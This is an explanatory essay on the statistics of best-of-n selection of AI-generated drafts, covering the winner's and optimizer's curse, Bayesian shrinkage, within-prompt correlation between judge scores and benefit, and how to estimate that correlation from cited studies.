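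Tail dependence can also occur when ratings and benefits each follow a bell curve, because it is a property of the copula, the joint distribution of the values' ranks. Kiriliouk and colleagues illustrate the Gumbel copula, whose high values tend to occur together. In the more strongly dependent of their two examples, the share of top cases that coincide levels off at 68% as the cutoff for "top" rises, by their formula. In their plots of weekly share-price losses from 2000 to 2013, JP Morgan's worst weeks often coincided with Citibank's, but much less often with IBM's.

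Ratings of AI responses could behave like the two banks if extreme ratings and extreme benefits had a common cause, such as a rare insight that users recognise at once and that also transforms their situation. They could instead follow the normal model if the best drafts owe their benefit to many small things, only some of which users notice. To find out which model fits better, developers would need to measure outcomes for many responses near the top of the ratings, and few do. The difference matters less for a developer who generates 100 drafts than for one who generates a million, because even in the normal model the top 1% by rating and the top 1% by benefit overlap substantially.

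### Whether this is only regression to the mean

Several readers told Lewis that he had described regression to the mean under a new name. He had already written that his diagram displays it. In the normal model, regression to the mean and the effect he described both come from a correlation below 1, and neither occurs without the other.

Regression to the mean is still distinct from the coming apart of the tails. The first is about expected value, or how much less beneficial the top-rated draft is than its rating suggests, while the second is about rank, meaning that another draft is often better. Outside the normal model, either can occur without the other.

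Suppose ratings contain no errors but exaggerate differences, so that each rating is the cube of the draft's benefit in standard deviations. A draft whose benefit is 2.5 standard deviations above average receives a rating of 15.6, which is 4.0 standard deviations above the average rating. But cubing preserves the drafts' order, so the top-rated draft is always the most beneficial. The correlation between ratings and benefit is 0.77, and a developer who knew only that figure might wrongly conclude that the top-rated draft is often not the best.

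If a developer corrects the ratings with a line fitted to past outcomes, then in the normal model the top-rated draft no longer falls short of its rating on average. But the correction leaves the drafts in the same order, so with 100 drafts at ρ = 0.7, the top-rated one is the best just as rarely as before.

A developer needs the expected value to decide what to promise users. Ranks matter when someone can check drafts by a slower, more accurate method, such as asking an expert. At ρ = 0.7, the four highest-rated of 100 drafts include the truly best one about half the time, so having an expert check those four gives the developer a much better chance of finding it than delivering the top-rated draft unchecked.

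Ranks can also mislead. Gwern points out that asking whether the same case comes first on both measures treats second place as no better than last. A user loses almost nothing by getting a draft that is only slightly less beneficial than the best one. He also warns against concluding that a predictor doesn't matter because the case that scores highest on it doesn't also have the highest outcome. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, this will happen in a large enough sample.

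### Why the top-rated draft is still the best bet

None of this means the developer should deliver a different draft. Lewis, writing partly for people choosing between charities, pointed out that some other charity is probably better than the one with the highest estimate, but we can't tell which from the estimates. Similarly, it is sensible to bet that a man who is 6 feet 11 inches tall is better at basketball than one who is 6 feet 4.

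In the normal model at ρ = 0.7, a draft rated 2.5 standard deviations above average has a 0.7% chance of being less beneficial than the average draft. It has a 96% chance of being more beneficial than a draft with an average rating, and about a 64% chance of being more beneficial than one rated 2.0 standard deviations above average. If it is the highest rated of 100 drafts, each of the other 99 is probably less beneficial, but at least one of them is probably more beneficial.

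### When measures of benefit disagree

So far, "the most beneficial draft" has had a single meaning. In 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander extended Lewis's argument to words such as "happiness", which cover several correlated things. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to score their lives from 0 to 10. Latin America ranks highest when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel, and Africa when they ask how meaningful people's lives are.

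These measures are all plausible. By any of them, a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggested that people learn the word "happy" from clear cases like this one, and that such cases don't settle which measure the word refers to. Two people could agree on nearly every comparison they make and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

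People can also disagree about what counts as benefit. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being, while Liang and colleagues measured the value of a purchase. A developer evaluating advice about a new job might measure the user's income a year later, their stress, or whether they regret the decision. A terrible draft would probably do badly on all three, but the best of 100 drafts for income may well not be the best for stress.

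The calculations above apply here too, with a second measure of benefit in place of the rating. If two measures of benefit have a correlation of 0.8, the best of 100 drafts by the first is also the best by the second only about a third of the time, even if the first is known perfectly. A more accurate reward model can't remove this gap, because the gap doesn't come from error. The size of the forgone benefit is also undefined until someone decides which measure counts.

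Alexander doubted that an oval describes the most extreme cases. In the normal model, a draft that is outstanding on one measure is still well above average on the other. But he argued that when people follow one moral theory to its limit, followers of another may find the result abominable, whereas in the normal model it would only be second best. Similarly, a user who followed advice that pushed income as high as possible might lose their health or their marriage. This would be hard to predict from an ordinary sample of drafts, in which higher income and greater well-being mostly go together.

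## The winner's curse: why the winning rating overstates benefit

The top-rated of 100 drafts is the best choice that the ratings support, but its rating usually overstates its benefit. Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates is enough to cause this. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the problem in 1971 while trying to explain why oil companies had earned so little on offshore drilling leases.

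### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The three engineers worked for Atlantic Richfield (Arco). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Several companies estimated the value of the same tract, and the one with the highest estimate tended to win it. A company could therefore be right on average about all the tracts it bid on and still have overvalued the ones it won. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes this argument and supports it with a mathematical model. The engineers called the effect the *winner's curse*.

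Thaler (1988) suggested auctioning a jar of coins to a class. He predicted that the average bid would be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. How often the curse occurs in real auctions is less certain, and *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that economists have often debated whether it exists.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of the same item. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered one person who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They proved that the chosen option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Best-of-n matches this second case because one reward model rates all the drafts.

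### The proof

Suppose ratings are in units of benefit and each one is unbiased, meaning that if raters assessed the same draft again and again with fresh errors, its average rating would equal its benefit. Suppose also that the most beneficial of the 100 drafts is worth 80 points, so its rating averages 80. The winning rating is never lower than that draft's rating, so it averages at least 80. But the winner's benefit is never more than 80, because no draft is worth more.

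In symbols, let R be a rating, B a benefit, w the top-rated draft and b the most beneficial one. Then

E[R of w] ≥ E[R of b] = E[B of b] ≥ E[B of w]

The first step holds because w has the highest rating, the second because ratings are unbiased, and the third because b has the highest benefit. The ratings don't have to be normally distributed, the drafts don't have to be equally easy to rate, and the rating errors don't have to be independent. If some other draft sometimes gets a higher rating than the best one, the first inequality is strict and the expected disappointment is greater than zero.

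Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, prove the first inequality for experiments that compare two options, such as two versions of a web page. They also split the disappointment into two parts, which correspond to the two inequalities:

disappointment = (winning rating − benefit of the best draft) + forgone benefit

For 100 drafts at ρ = 0.7, the normal model gives a winning rating of 3.58 standard deviations of benefit above the average draft. The benefit of the best draft is typically 2.51 above average, and that of the winner is 1.76. The winning rating therefore overstates the winner's benefit by 1.83. Of this, 1.07 is the gap between the winning rating and the best draft's benefit, and 0.75 is the benefit the user loses because the system doesn't always choose the best draft (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

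### Three options worth nothing

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With thirty options of zero value, the highest estimate averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on LessWrong.

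Smith and Winkler then gave the options different true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced most of the results after a consultant alerted them to an error in their simulation. The table gives four of the sixteen cases. The gap is the difference in true value between neighbouring options, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
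|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters because disappointment falls much more slowly than the original paper suggested. Even when the best option wins 92% of the time, the winning estimate is too high by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The original figures are within about 0.01 of the first part of Berman and colleagues' split, which is how much the winning estimate exceeds the best option's value. They appear to omit the value lost by choosing the wrong option, which is 0.32 when the gap is 1.

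The top row also shows why a high rating may not mean a good choice. If all 100 drafts of the job advice were equally useful, and rating errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's rating would still be about 25 points above average. The user would be no better or worse off than with any other draft.

### The curse in best-of-n

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same normal model, and its formula also gives a disappointment of 1.83 for 100 drafts at ρ = 0.7. Hu and Tang point out that the real part of the winner's advantage follows the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring. The disappointment is the rest of the apparent advantage.

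A user could be lucky and get more benefit than the winning rating implied, but in this example that happens in only about one prompt in 100 (calculated numerically).

The overstatement persists however many users an assistant serves. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) discusses a case in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options by their estimated payoffs, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole plan. That average is systematically too high. If an assistant chooses between two drafts for each of a million prompts, and ρ is 0.7, the winning ratings average 0.81 standard deviations above a typical draft while the benefits average 0.39. Adding more prompts reduces the random error in these averages but doesn't close the gap between them.

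Even a single new draft can lead to the winner's curse if the system delivers it only when its rating beats that of a default answer. Hu and Tang give an example in which a new version is worse than the current one by some amount e, and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of e. The measured difference is right on average across all such new versions, but among those that appear better than the current one, it is too high by an average of 1.53e.

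They also measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model from the Qwen family wrote four new instructions and scored them on a small set of questions. It kept the best one if that instruction scored higher than the current one. Another 600 questions, which the system never used for selection, gave a better estimate of accuracy. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

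For choices made in the first round, their model predicted the average overstatement well. It predicted 9.0 points with 16 questions and 3.8 with 64, and the observed values were 9.1 and 3.2. On some individual tasks it was wrong by several points. The scores measure correct answers, not people's approval, so the experiment isolates the effect of noisy measurement from any taste for flattery that raters share.

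In the same experiments, some winning scores greatly overstated the improvement, both when the real gain was large and when it was small. GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, chose among its candidates using 16 questions. On one classification task, its scores implied an improvement of 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On another, they implied 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2, within the margin of error of zero. A developer who saw only the winning scores would know that both were probably too high, but not that the second real gain was close to zero.

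### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler propose to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is a description of how the true values are likely to be spread before anyone estimates them. They call this "disciplined skepticism". For the job advice, the prior describes how much the model's drafts usually help and how much they differ. If benefits and errors are both normal, the corrected rating is

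average benefit + reliability × (rating − average benefit)

*Reliability* is the variance of benefit divided by the variance of benefit plus error, which equals ρ² when raters judge all the drafts with equal accuracy. In the earlier example, the average benefit is 50 points, ρ is 0.7, and the top rating of 100 drafts averages about 86. The corrected value of that rating is 50 + 0.49 × 36, or about 68, which is also the winner's average benefit.

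This works because the corrected rating is a draft's expected benefit given everything the developer knows about it, and the system uses only the ratings to pick its winner. So for any set of ratings, the winner's expected benefit equals its corrected rating, and the two are also equal on average over all possible sets. The formula doesn't include the number of drafts. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, a draft rated 86 has an expected benefit of 68 whether it beat three others or 99.

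Smith and Winkler explain why choosing the draft with the highest corrected rating should not disappoint on average. Corrected ratings are right on average for drafts with the same rating, which is what the developer knows when choosing, whereas raw ratings are right on average for drafts with the same benefit. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quoted this explanation after another reader objected that the correction only produces new estimates, so choosing the highest of those should disappoint again.

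If ratings contain any errors, they can't be right in both ways, so the corrected ratings are too low for truly excellent drafts. In the example, a draft worth 80 points gets a corrected rating of about 65 on average, because the developer can't distinguish it from lesser drafts that raters happened to like.

Correcting every rating with the same reliability doesn't change the drafts' order, so the system still delivers the same one. Gelman likewise stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate rather than a bad decision.

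### When some ratings are more reliable than others

The correction can change the choice if one draft's rating is more reliable than the other's. Suppose one person rates draft A 2.0 standard deviations of benefit above average, and six people rate draft B an average of 1.5 above. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4 and the raters' errors are independent, the average of six has a reliability of 0.8.

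Draft A's rating shrinks to 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8, and draft B's shrinks to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Draft B now ranks higher, and in the normal model it has about a 67% chance of being more beneficial. Draft A would have needed a raw rating above 3.0 to rank higher. Choosing by raw ratings favours drafts that few people have rated, or that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, because their ratings vary more and reach extremes more often.

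A commenter on the LessWrong essay gave an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Nine others have labels with large random errors, the highest of which is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so a person who trusted the highest label would get five fewer coins than one who took the box labelled 50.

Shrinkage raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, whereas pessimistic selection penalises every uncertain draft. If the average rating is 0, a draft with a rating of −1.0 and a reliability of 0.4 rises to −0.4, since its low rating may also be a mistake.

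### Ratings that don't claim to measure benefit

A critic could object that ratings can't overstate benefit because they don't measure it. A thumbs-up has no dollar value, and reward scores have no natural zero. This is a fair objection to applying Smith and Winkler's theorem to raw reward scores, because the theorem assumes that a draft's average rating equals its benefit, and few rating systems are built to satisfy that assumption.

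The disappointment appears when someone converts ratings into estimates of benefit. A developer does this by reporting that selected answers are "two standard deviations better", and a user does it informally by relying more on an answer because others rated it highly. The size of the error depends on how the ratings are converted. Using a line fitted to past outcomes removes the error on average, but only if the new drafts resemble the old ones.

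### When the prior is unknown

The Bayesian guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. In the example with a top rating of 86, the true standard deviation of benefit among drafts was 10 points. A developer who thought it was 20 would shrink the rating only to 78, and one who thought it was 5 would shrink it to 57. The winner's actual benefit is 68, so either mistake leaves an error of about 11 points, compared with 18 for the uncorrected rating.

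*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post from the effective altruism community, argues that the curse is especially worrying for charitable projects with large and poorly understood uncertainty. Bayesian corrections don't fully solve the problem for these projects, because nobody has a large set of similar projects with known results to base a prior on.

Developers of AI systems are in a better position because they can generate many drafts for the same prompt and have people rate some of them twice. The disagreement between the two ratings gives the variance of rater noise. Subtracting that from the variance of the ratings leaves an estimate of how much the drafts really differ. This approach is called a hierarchical model because the data help to determine the prior. Gelman uses one, as do Smith and Winkler. But the subtraction only removes errors that change from one rating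 to the next. If both raters like a draft for its confident tone, the calculation counts their shared taste as a real difference in benefit.

Hu and Tang tested a correction of this type on runs that had used 256 questions for selection, recalculating the scores from only 16 of those questions. On average, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the truth afterwards, but the estimate from a single run was imprecise. Across 151 complete runs, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but errors in particular settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

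A correction may also be unnecessary. Berman and colleagues compared several methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate performed best when the options differed greatly, and they also recommended it for choosing between options. Corrections can make estimates more variable, so a developer may get a less biased estimate for the winner but have less confidence that the winner beats the current default.

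### Checking the winner with fresh ratings

Developers can estimate the winner's benefit without a prior by having people rate it again. If they choose a draft using ratings from 25 people, they can ask another 25 to rate it and use only the second set to estimate its benefit. The errors in the new ratings didn't affect the selection, so they average zero if the ratings are unbiased. Statisticians call this *sample splitting* when they divide existing data, using one part to choose and the other to estimate.

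Splitting the ratings makes the choice of winner less accurate. If ρ is 0.7 with all the ratings and the errors are pure rater noise, using only half of them to choose reduces ρ to 0.57. The expected gain from 100 drafts then falls from 1.76 to 1.43. Collecting new ratings for the winner alone avoids this loss without having to re-rate the other 99 drafts. Hu and Tang did something similar by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias using a tenth of the resources the search needed, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

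Fresh data can't remove an error that is repeated in the second estimate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine decisions that people choose and then evaluate with predictive models. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported benefits from such decisions, and 53 of them relied on a model's predictions of outcomes that nobody had observed.

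In one of their examples, a treatment can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The outcome climbs steadily to 100 at 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. A straight line fits almost all of this well, with a typical error of about 6 points. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks 1, where the model predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is zero. Fitting a second line to fresh data gives the same prediction. In the job example, the setting could be how firmly a draft recommends moving. Firmer advice might help until it leaves out the one warning the user needed, and a reward model that had seen few such drafts could still give them the highest scores.

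A model can have this problem even if it is flexible enough to represent the truth. When data is limited, developers usually regularise such models, which means limiting how closely they fit chance patterns in the data. Bastani and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can be nearly identical in models trained on separate samples, in which case the second model repeats the first one's error and appears to confirm it.

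They also simulated placing refugees in 43 locations, in a setup where no placement policy could raise the overall employment rate. The models were accurate on ordinary cases, yet the gains estimated from them were around 60%. Published studies of real refugee placement had used similar methods to estimate gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those gains were false, and one of the research groups has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions.

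Such estimates use outcomes that people experienced. In the refugee case, they count only refugees who happened to be placed where the new policy would have sent them, and give more weight to the less likely placements. The same method would waste most of the data for best-of-100, since a user who receives a random draft has only a one-in-100 chance of getting the top-rated one. A developer could instead give some users the top-rated draft and others a random draft, then ask both groups weeks later how things had turned out. Asking another 25 people to rate the winner would be quicker, but if they share the first raters' taste for confident answers, their ratings will also be too high.

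## Which correlation between ratings and benefit the calculation needs

The gain from best-of-n and the size of the winner's curse both depend on ρ, which is the correlation, among drafts written for one prompt, between the score the system selects by and the benefit to the user. A developer might take ρ from a study that reports a correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 between ratings and outcomes, but a published correlation can be much higher or lower than ρ.

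### Differences between prompts

Some questions are easier to help with than others. Nearly every draft about how to word a resignation letter may be useful and well liked, while nearly every draft about a dispute already in court may be neither. If a study pools drafts from many prompts, its correlation between ratings and benefit partly reflects these differences between prompts. Best-of-n can't use those differences, because it chooses only among answers to the same prompt.

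Let s_R be the share of the variance in ratings that lies between prompts, and s_B the same share for benefit. Then

pooled ρ = √(s_R × s_B) × ρ_between + √((1 − s_R)(1 − s_B)) × ρ_within

The between-prompt correlation compares each prompt's average rating with its average benefit. The within-prompt correlation compares how far each draft's rating is above or below its prompt's average with how far its benefit is above or below the prompt's average. Suppose the between-prompt correlation is 0.95, the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, and ratings and benefit each have half their variance between prompts and half within them. The pooled correlation is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.73, but the correlation that applies when choosing among drafts for the same prompt is 0.5.

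A developer who used a correlation of 0.73 would expect the top-rated of 100 drafts to be 1.82 standard deviations better than a random one. The real gain is 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25 standard deviations of the drafts for one prompt. Those drafts differ less than drafts for all prompts, so the gain is 0.89 pooled standard deviations, about half of what the developer expected.

Landesberg (2026) measured this difference in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four responses. GPT-5 served as the judge, scoring each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The pooled correlation was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the gain that perfect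 selection would have brought.

In that data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula above, a judge that ranked the prompts perfectly but ordered the responses to each one at random would still have a pooled correlation of 0.77. That is within the range of 0.7 to 0.9, yet best-of-n with such a judge would do no better than picking a response at random.

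Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In the normal model, selection achieves a share ρ of the possible gain. The shares in the last column are within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, and well below the pooled correlation. The rule is only approximate. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, selection achieved 87% of the possible gain with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63. The reference scores are proxies for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, and nobody measured what happened to the users.

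The four responses in the main test came from different models or different instructions, whereas best-of-n usually draws all its drafts from one model. In a pilot with four fresh drafts per prompt from a single model, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The judge picked the best draft 27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

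The pooled correlation also depends on which candidates are included. It rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test. The judge easily spotted the bad responses but was no better than before at choosing among the good ones.

The judge was weak partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% on a set of matched pairs. But in two smaller tests that compared every pair among four responses, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately.

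Machine translation researchers ran into the pooling problem earlier because they routinely test automatic scores against human ones. According to *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), the field's main yearly competition traditionally averaged the correlations within each source sentence, switched to pooling in 2021, and reported both in 2022. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes an extreme case from the 2024 competition, a scoring program that received only the source sentence, not the translation. It gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so it was useless for choosing among them. Its pooled correlation with human scores was still 0.26, which placed it 13th out of 26.

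### From the reward model's score to benefit

Most systems select by a reward model's score, not by people's ratings. A study that reports a correlation of 0.8 between people's ratings and benefit therefore leaves out a step. Suppose the score has a correlation of a = 0.65 with ratings, and ratings have a correlation of b = 0.8 with benefit, both within prompts. Then

correlation of score with benefit = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × c

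Here c is the correlation between the part of the score that ratings don't predict and the part of benefit that ratings don't predict. If these parts are unrelated, c is zero, and the correlation between score and benefit is the product of their correlations with ratings, 0.52. The expected gain from 100 drafts then falls from 2.01 standard deviations to 1.30.

If the leftovers are related, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.98. *when is correlation transitive*, an essay on LessWrong, proves that these limits can't be narrowed without further information. It also shows that the average correlation is ab if every direction of the leftovers is equally likely. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) applies the same kind of limit to correlations taken from separate studies, where two positive correlations don't guarantee that the third is positive.

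In the job example, c would be positive if the reward model gave higher scores to drafts that mention the notice period, which users overlook but later benefit from. It would be negative if the model gave higher scores to long drafts that users like no better and that make the useful part hard to find.

The figure of 0.65 is close to what Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found for customer support at a consumer-goods company. They used GPT-4.1 to predict each customer's overall satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, from the transcripts of 8,880 conversations. Of these, 385 chats had both a prediction and a customer rating on the same scale, which the model wasn't given. The rank correlation between the two (the correlation between positions in the two orderings) was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.71. In the normal model, this corresponds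 to an ordinary correlation of about 0.67.

Hong and Potteiger also give correlations of 0.81 and 0.91. They obtained the first by removing conversations where the prediction differed from the customer's rating by three points or more, and the second by removing those where it differed by two or more. As they point out, this doesn't validate the method, because the model hasn't been shown to identify such conversations by itself. A developer choosing a draft doesn't know which predictions will be that far off.

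Even 0.65 may be too high for best-of-n. GPT-4.1 read finished conversations, including the customers' replies, but a reward model has to score a draft before the user has reacted to it. The correlation also pools conversations about different problems. However, the sample may have lowered the correlation. Only about 6% of conversations had a rating, and the customers who left one seem to have been more satisfied than the rest, which narrows the range and can lower a correlation. The study comes from Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the predictions, and it covers one company over 30 days.

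The model's large errors suggest that the leftovers are related to benefit. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats in which the model was off by two points or more. In 23 of the 39 where it predicted too high a rating, the assistant was polite and fluent but hadn't finished what the customer asked for. In 29 of the 44 where it predicted too low a rating, the problem was unsolved but the customer was pleased anyway, often because the assistant had passed the case on. If benefit means getting the problem solved, the first group lowers c and the second raises it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because the study didn't follow up the outcomes.

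Predictions can be much worse than this. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, predicted how satisfied people were with AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. Their best method reached a rank correlation of 0.42 in a laboratory study and 0.47 on a search company's logs, but it used what people did after seeing the overview, such as clicking a link or searching again. A system has only the query and the overview when it selects, and the best methods limited to those reached 0.33 and 0.36. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.8 gives 0.29.

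### How much more raters help

Averaging ratings reduces rater noise but not stable error, so extra raters raise ρ only up to a limit. In benefit's own units, suppose benefit has a variance of 1, stable error 0.5625 and one person's noise 1. The average of k ratings has a noise variance of 1/k, so

ρ = 1/√(1 + 0.5625 + 1/k)

The correlation between ratings and benefit is 0.62 with one rater, 0.74 with four and 0.79 with 25. It never exceeds 0.8, however many raters there are. A correlation measured with the average rating from 25 people is therefore too high to use for a system that selects responses by a single click.

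A second person's rating can overstate the benefit of the winning draft. Suppose one person rates each of 100 drafts and a second person rates the winner. With the same numbers, the covariance between the two people's ratings is 1.5625, because they share both benefit and stable error, and the variance of the first rating is 2.5625. For each point by which the first rating exceeds the average, the second person's rating exceeds it by 1.5625/2.5625 = 0.61 points on average, but benefit does so by only 1/2.5625 = 0.39 points.

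The winner's first rating averages 4.01 standard deviations of benefit above the average draft. Its second rating averages 2.45 and its benefit 1.57. The second rating is therefore still 0.88 too high, though a developer who saw the drop might take it for the draft's true value.

As the number of raters grows, a second set of ratings becomes more reassuring but less informative. Suppose 25 people rate every draft and another 25 rate the winner. For each point the winner scored above the mean in the first ratings, its second average is expected to be 0.98 points above the mean, but its benefit is still expected to be only 0.62 points above the mean.

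Rater noise also complicates the chain from score to ratings to benefit. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly what raters have in common, which is benefit plus stable error. Its score correlates at 0.8 with benefit and at 0.78 with one person's ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.62 with benefit. Multiplying the last two correlations gives 0.49, far below the true 0.8. The multiplication fails because that person's careless clicks affect the ratings but neither the score nor the benefit, so the parts of the score and the benefit that the ratings don't predict are positively correlated.

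This could also apply to Hong and Potteiger's figure, since each rating came from a single customer. One customer praised the assistant, gave it the lowest score, and explained that they had just "wanted to press something". To chain correlations safely, a developer should correlate both the score and the benefit with the average rating from many raters.

### Noise in the measure of benefit

Outcomes are hard to measure too, and this makes the observed correlation too low. A user who answers a well-being survey three weeks after taking advice may have slept badly or just received a tax bill. Let r be the outcome measure's reliability, which is again the share of variance due to real differences in benefit. The measure then has a correlation of √r with benefit. If the rest of its variance is unrelated to benefit and to ratings, the correlations multiply as before, and the observed correlation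 is ρ√r. Turning this round gives the correction for attenuation:

ρ = observed correlation / √r

With an observed correlation of 0.56 and a reliability of 0.64, ρ is 0.56/0.8 = 0.70.

A fuller version of the formula also divides by the square root of the ratings' reliability. That version is wrong for best-of-n if the system will keep selecting by the same noisy ratings. In the example with one rater, it would raise the correlation from 0.62 to 0.80, which only an unlimited number of raters could achieve.

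The correction can overshoot if the noise in the outcome measure isn't independent of the ratings. Cheerful people may rate advice generously and also report high well-being later. People who liked the advice may remember it as having worked. Both would raise the observed correlation even if the advice hadn't helped, and dividing by √r would enlarge the error. If the corrected figure is above 1, either an assumption has failed or the sample is too small.

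The reliability, r, should also be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from which draft the user received. Researchers often estimate reliability by giving the same people a survey twice within a few days. That detects careless answers but misses influences unrelated to the draft, such as a tax bill that lowers both scores. The draft's share of the variation may be tiny. If it is 4%, then √r is 0.2, so even perfect ratings would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome measure, and an observed correlation of 0.14 would mean that ρ is 0.7.

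Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the sampling error by five. With 2,302 people, the number in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, an observed correlation of 0.14 would be consistent with a ρ between about 0.5 and 0.9, even if the developer knew the 4% exactly. So a low correlation between ratings and later well-being, which some studies of real users report, is weak evidence that ratings are a poor guide to benefit.

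### How to estimate ρ for best-of-n

To find the right ρ, a developer needs several responses to each prompt, drawn from the model that will write the drafts and scored by whatever will select among them. If someone can also measure the benefit of each response, as Liang and colleagues did with simulated shoppers, the developer can then calculate ρ. DiIanni and Deutsch take the differences in score and reference value between every two candidates for the same item, then correlate these differences across all items. When every prompt has the same number of responses, this gives exactly the within-prompt correlation. If a study reports only how often ratings put two responses to one prompt in the right order, the arcsine formula for two drafts converts that frequency into ρ.

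With real advice, each user can follow only one draft. The trial suggested earlier for checking winners can still help if it gives a random draft to a random subset of users and the developer has scored all the drafts for their prompts. Because the trial picks the draft at random, the draft's rating relative to the prompt's other drafts is unrelated to the user's circumstances. The developer can then fit a line that predicts the outcome from this relative rating.

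The slope of that line is enough to estimate the gain. Suppose outcomes rise by 4 points for each extra rating point, and the ratings of drafts for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the normal model, best-of-100 then gains 4 × 0.5 × 2.51, or about 5 points. Noise in the outcomes makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it, so this estimate needs no correction for attenuation. The forgone benefit is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the drafts' true benefits vary. To measure that variation, the developer would need to find groups of users with nearly the same question and give each draft to several users in a group.

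The subset can be small if the measurements are good. With reference scores for a random 10% of the prompts, Landesberg estimated the share of the possible gain at 23% (interval 17% to 29%), compared with 21% with scores for all of them. Concentrating on prompts where the judge's top scores were close made the estimate less precise than choosing prompts at random.

Following only the winners would give the wrong correlation. Their ratings are all high and vary little, so other causes account for a larger share of the variation in benefit. If ρ is 0.8 among all drafts, it is about 0.5 among the winners of best-of-100. But the developer should follow some winners as well, because few random drafts have such high ratings. If the winners do much worse than the fitted line predicts, the relation between rating and benefit changes at high ratings, and no single value of ρ describes it.

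## When rating errors are heavy-tailed or larger for bad responses

In the normal model, extra drafts always help if ratings and benefit are positively correlated, so when they stop helping, one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Rating errors may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors occur much more often than in a normal distribution, or they may be larger for bad drafts than for good ones. Researchers usually discuss both cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

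### The likelier route to an extreme rating

Suppose again that a rating is benefit plus error. A draft can get a very high rating through large benefit, large error or some of each. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains why which of these is most likely depends on the shape of the tails of the benefit and error distributions.

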